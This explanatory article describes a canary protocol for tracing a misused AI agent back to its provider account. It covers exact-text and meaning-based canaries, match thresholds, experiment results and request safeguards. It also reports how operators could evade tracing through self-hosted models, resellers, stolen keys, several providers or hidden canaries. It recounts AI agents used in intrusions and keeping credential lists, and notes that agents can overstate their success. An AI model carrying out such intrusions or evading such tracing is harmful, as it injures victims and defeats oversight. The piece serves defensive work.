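A provider can't easily find one session among millions from a complaint about a forum post. Chocron and colleagues propose bridging this observability gap with a canary, which is content that a service places where the agent will read it so that the provider can later find it in its logs. In the invented case, their protocol would work like this:

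1. **Inject.** The forum replies to the agent's post with a message containing a new case number, such as HSF-7K2Q94, and records when the agent opens it.
2. **Request.** The forum, or an organisation acting for it, sends the provider the case number and a short period around that time. The period has to allow for queues and inaccurate clocks.
3. **Search.** The provider checks what every session active in that period gave the model to read.
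4. **Return.** The provider ranks the matching sessions. It can then act on the account itself or pass the result on for investigation.

The forum can deliver the code directly because the agent reads replies. To reach an agent that ignores incoming messages, a service has to guess where the agent will go next, place the canary there in advance and set up an alert for when something reads it. If the guess is wrong, the agent never reads the canary and the provider finds nothing, but nobody is blamed by mistake.

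The forum should send the code only to the suspected session, because a code on a public page will also appear in the logs for any reader who asked an AI assistant to summarise that page. The code should be plain text for the provider to find, and never an instruction to the agent.

A service may not need to plant anything, because Chocron and colleagues' definition includes any long piece of text the agent has read that is unique within the period searched. An error page with its own request number would work if the service kept the exact version it sent. The script's file name could also help until it becomes public.

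### Exact text or meaning

A case number is an exact-text canary, which Chocron and colleagues call "lexical". It is easy to search for and rarely appears by chance, but ordinary processing can destroy it. Speech recognition may mishear a code read out over the phone. A browsing agent may summarise a page before the model sees it, and a long-running agent may shorten old messages. Codes in visible text or file names are more likely to reach the model than codes in a page's hidden fields.

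The alternative is a "semantic" canary, which is carried by meaning. The service gives its message certain properties, such as an anxious tone or a particular way of framing a problem. On a web page, these might be the page's purpose and layout. Such properties tend to survive a summary or a paraphrase, and the provider uses a classifier to look for them.

Many ordinary messages are anxious, so a single property like anxiety isn't enough to identify the agent's session. The service therefore picks *k* properties at random from a longer list and keeps its choice secret from the agent's operator. The provider counts a session as a match if it finds at least *m* of the *k*. Setting *m* lower than *k* allows for properties that get lost in transit or that the classifier misses.

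### How many matches to require

An invented example shows how much depends on *m*. Suppose each property occurs independently in 10% of sessions, the service chose nine, and 100,000 unrelated sessions fall within the period. The expected number of chance matches is:

**100,000 × the sum, from *i* = *m* to 9, of C(9, *i*) × 0.1ⁱ × 0.9⁹⁻ⁱ**

C(9, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* properties from nine. There are 126 ways to choose five, which gives a probability of about 0.083% for exactly five. Adding the probabilities for six, seven, eight and nine brings the total to 0.089%, or about 89 sessions.

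| Properties required | Expected chance matches among 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 89 |
| 6 of 9 | 6 |
| 7 of 9 | 0.3 |

Real properties aren't independent. An anxious message, for example, is also more likely to be urgent. When Chocron and colleagues required six of nine properties to match in their conversation test, 0.20% of unmarked conversations matched, which would be 200 in 100,000 rather than the six calculated above. A provider should therefore measure its false matches on real sessions that contain no canary. A stricter rule also misses more of the right sessions. Requiring four of the nine properties found 99.4% of marked conversations, while requiring six found 79.0%.

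### Three experiments

Chocron and colleagues tested both kinds of canary in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 exchanges of 12 turns each with a small language model and used a list of 30 writing patterns as properties. For the web, they marked pages drawn from a sample of 10,000 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked pages. For cyber attacks, they built an agent and gave it 15 hacking exercises on isolated practice websites.

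The exact-text codes worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to remove them. The provider's search recovered every code planted in a conversation or in a practice site's responses. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the code to the model. Even when a language model extracted the page's content first, each visible code in the published comparison got through more than 60% of the time.

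The results for canaries carried by meaning were less clear-cut:

| Setting | Properties required | Marked sessions found | Unmarked sessions that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Conversation | 6 of 9 | 79.0% | 0.20% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Web | 5 of 5 | 86.3% | 2.0% |
| Web | 6 of 7 | 76.7% | 0.23% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |
| Cyber | 7 of 7 | 96.9% | 1.8% |

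Even the lowest of these false-match rates would leave the provider with about 200 wrong candidates among 100,000 sessions, so it would be reckless to suspend an account on this match alone. A canary of this kind produces a shortlist, which the provider has to narrow with other evidence, such as what each session was doing at the time of the forum post.

The cyber figures are the least certain. The 96.4% appears to mean 27 of 28 sessions, and the false-match rate is based on only 150 unmarked sessions. In the web and cyber tests, the marked material was also longer than the unmarked, which gave the classifier more data and may have inflated the results. None of the tests used a provider's live logs.

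The computation a search needs depends on how many sessions were active in the period, not on the size of the whole log. Chocron and colleagues timed exact-text searches on 2,000 to 13,000 documents and found that the time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching the tokens, the units in which a model reads text, was about twice as fast as searching the characters. A large provider may have far more sessions to check, but it can divide them among many machines. Searching by meaning takes more computation because a classifier has to score every session. For both kinds of search, an accurate time from the service lets the provider check a shorter period, and halving the period roughly halves the work.

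An operator who tries to keep canaries away from the model also keeps out information that the agent needs. In one set of hacking runs, attempts to hide the canaries reduced the share of exercises the agent solved from 39% to 17%. An operator who discarded anything that might contain a canary would have thrown away 84.0% of unmarked conversations or 45.9% of unmarked web pages. The hacking figures are noisy, because the solve rate ranged from 21% to 50% when canaries were planted and not hidden. They still suggest that hiding canaries makes the agent much less effective, though an operator with plenty of time might accept that.

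### Joining two services through one account

Chocron and colleagues trace one interaction to one account. Their method also suggests a way to link activity on two services, though this is an inference from the paper and they did not test it. The forum and the code host would each give the agent a different code, then send their codes and times to the provider. The provider would check whether both codes lead to the same account, so neither service would have to show the other its records.

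| What the provider finds | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Both codes in one session | The same session used both services |
| The codes in two sessions of one account | One operator, and perhaps one campaign, unless several people use the account |
| The codes in two accounts | Separate operators, or one operator with several accounts |
| Only one of the codes | The other agent may use a different provider, or its code never reached the model |

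Finding two exact codes in one session would be about the strongest possible evidence of a link. Canaries carried by meaning need more care, especially with large customers. If 2% of unrelated sessions match by chance, an account with 1,000 sessions in the period would produce about 20 false matches for each canary. In that case, the provider should require both canaries in the same session.

### Where the trace stops

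The protocol can't find an agent whose operator runs an open model on their own hardware, though it covers open models that a company hosts for its customers. If the operator rents the hardware, the cloud company at least knows who is paying for it.

Some operators use more than one provider, as attackers did when they broke into Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Paganini (2026), in *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies*, reports that they sent more than 1,000 prompts to Claude Code and analysed the stolen data with OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Anthropic's log would therefore have covered much of the intrusion, and OpenAI's much of the later analysis. A canary in a stolen tax record might have appeared only in OpenAI's log. Suspending the Claude account would have disrupted the break-ins, but the attackers could still have analysed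 the data they had already stolen.

Accounts of the attack differ, although they all rely on Gambit Security. Check Point's *AI attacks are no longer experimental* (2026) describes a single operator attacking nine agencies, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. Paganini counts ten agencies and a financial institution. According to SC Media, Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reported breach. Check Point adds that researchers discovered the campaign only after they recovered material from the attacker's servers. Schneier's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* reports that Anthropic then investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts.

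A responder should therefore send a canary to every provider the agent might be using. Providers can also alert one another. Anthropic found a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversations and other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Anthropic shared the details with those companies.

The account in the log may belong to a reseller or other intermediary, which then has to search its own records for the customer, which a dishonest one won't do. Anthropic reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot secretly passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days through a network of 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If one of those customers' agents had read a canary, it would have appeared in Anthropic's logs, even though the customer believed the agent was using Moonshot's own model.

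If the agent used a stolen key, the provider's log leads to the key's owner, not the thief. One hacktivist in the same report ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. The problem is probably growing, since SecurityBrief reports Google's finding that underground prices for AI credentials more than doubled in 2026. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) also describes attackers who register and replace accounts automatically. A match therefore identifies an account, and the provider still has to find out who was using it. Payment records and identity checks can help, but fraudsters fake those too.

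Short log retention is another limit. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores no prompts, and a search by meaning may depend on data that the provider keeps only briefly. The request to preserve logs should therefore go out no later than the canary.

Finally, the provider may be investigating itself, as OpenAI was in July 2026, whereas Chocron and colleagues assume an honest provider. The request should cover the provider's internal runs as well as its customers' accounts. The requester can check that a search works by placing a second code in its own session with that provider. If the search doesn't find that code, a negative answer about the agent means little. This check can't show whether the provider left out its internal runs. Finding that out would take an outside auditor with access to the logs.

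### Who may ask for a search

The same protocol could expose people who have done nothing wrong. A company could plant a code on its website to learn which competitor's agent was reading its prices. Someone could email a code to an anonymous critic who uses an AI assistant to read email, then ask the provider to identify the account holder. The provider can't tell from the code whether the request concerns a real break-in.

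Chocron and colleagues would have the provider accept requests only from accountable organisations, such as police forces, infrastructure companies and platforms' abuse teams. The provider would verify who is asking, require a legitimate reason, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. It would not tell the operator about the search. The requester would never see unrelated sessions, and somebody would review each match before the provider acted on it.

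These rules are sensible, but a volunteer wiki would need a larger organisation to ask on its behalf. The rules also do not specify how much the provider should reveal. It could start by confirming only that it found a match and has preserved the records. That is enough for the provider to stop the agent and for the services to know their link was right. The provider can withhold the operator's name until it receives legal process or the operator consents.

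The requester should also have to show that the session that received the code did something harmful. This would rule out requests from the company watching its competitors, and most requests meant to unmask a critic. Anthropic publishes half-yearly reports on government requests for data, and providers could similarly report how many canary searches were requested and how many they refused.

### Stopping the agent in the right order

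Once the provider has identified the account, it is usually better to do a few things before suspending it, because the operator will realize from the suspension that somebody has noticed, and the agent may have left behind things that still work without it.

| Step | Who acts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Preserve evidence | Provider and services | Save the matching sessions, account records and service logs |
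| 2. Warn affected services | Provider | Tell each service which of its accounts or systems the agent used |
| 3. Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Cancel stolen passwords, access tokens and open sessions |
| 4. Suspend | Provider | Cut off every account or key in the campaign at the same time |
| 5. Confirm | Everyone | Check that activity has stopped on each service |

The provider's log is often the best source for deciding whom to warn. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude kept files listing the services it had discovered and the credentials it had collected, according to Anthropic. Such a list may include organisations that have noticed nothing. An agent can overstate its success, so the warning should ask each organisation to check its systems rather than say it has been breached.

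The middle steps should happen within minutes of one another. An agent that loses a password may look for another, so the provider should be ready to suspend it as soon as the issuers have cancelled the credentials. If the agent is using a stolen key, the provider should cancel the key but leave the owner's account open, because the owner's business may depend on it. If the agent is part of one of the provider's own tests, staff need to stop the whole run, not just one session.

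If an agent is deleting data or endangering people, the provider should cut off the agent's access to the model at once instead of following this sequence, and save the evidence at the same time. It can do both because the log is on its own systems. In the espionage case, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them over the ten days. This probably limited the damage but also warned the operators while the investigation was still going on.

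Confirming that the agent has stopped takes the longest, because its activity may continue even when the provider's log shows no new requests. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it attributes to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. In another case, scheduled jobs kept renewing stolen access tokens and copying files from victims' cloud storage without human involvement. Such jobs can continue after the agent loses access to its model. Each service should therefore look for new logins, unfamiliar accounts and scheduled tasks that the agent created, and repeat the search a day and a week later. Any service that restores its systems should use a backup from before the agent's first recorded action, because one attacker in Anthropic's report had tampered with a victim's backups.
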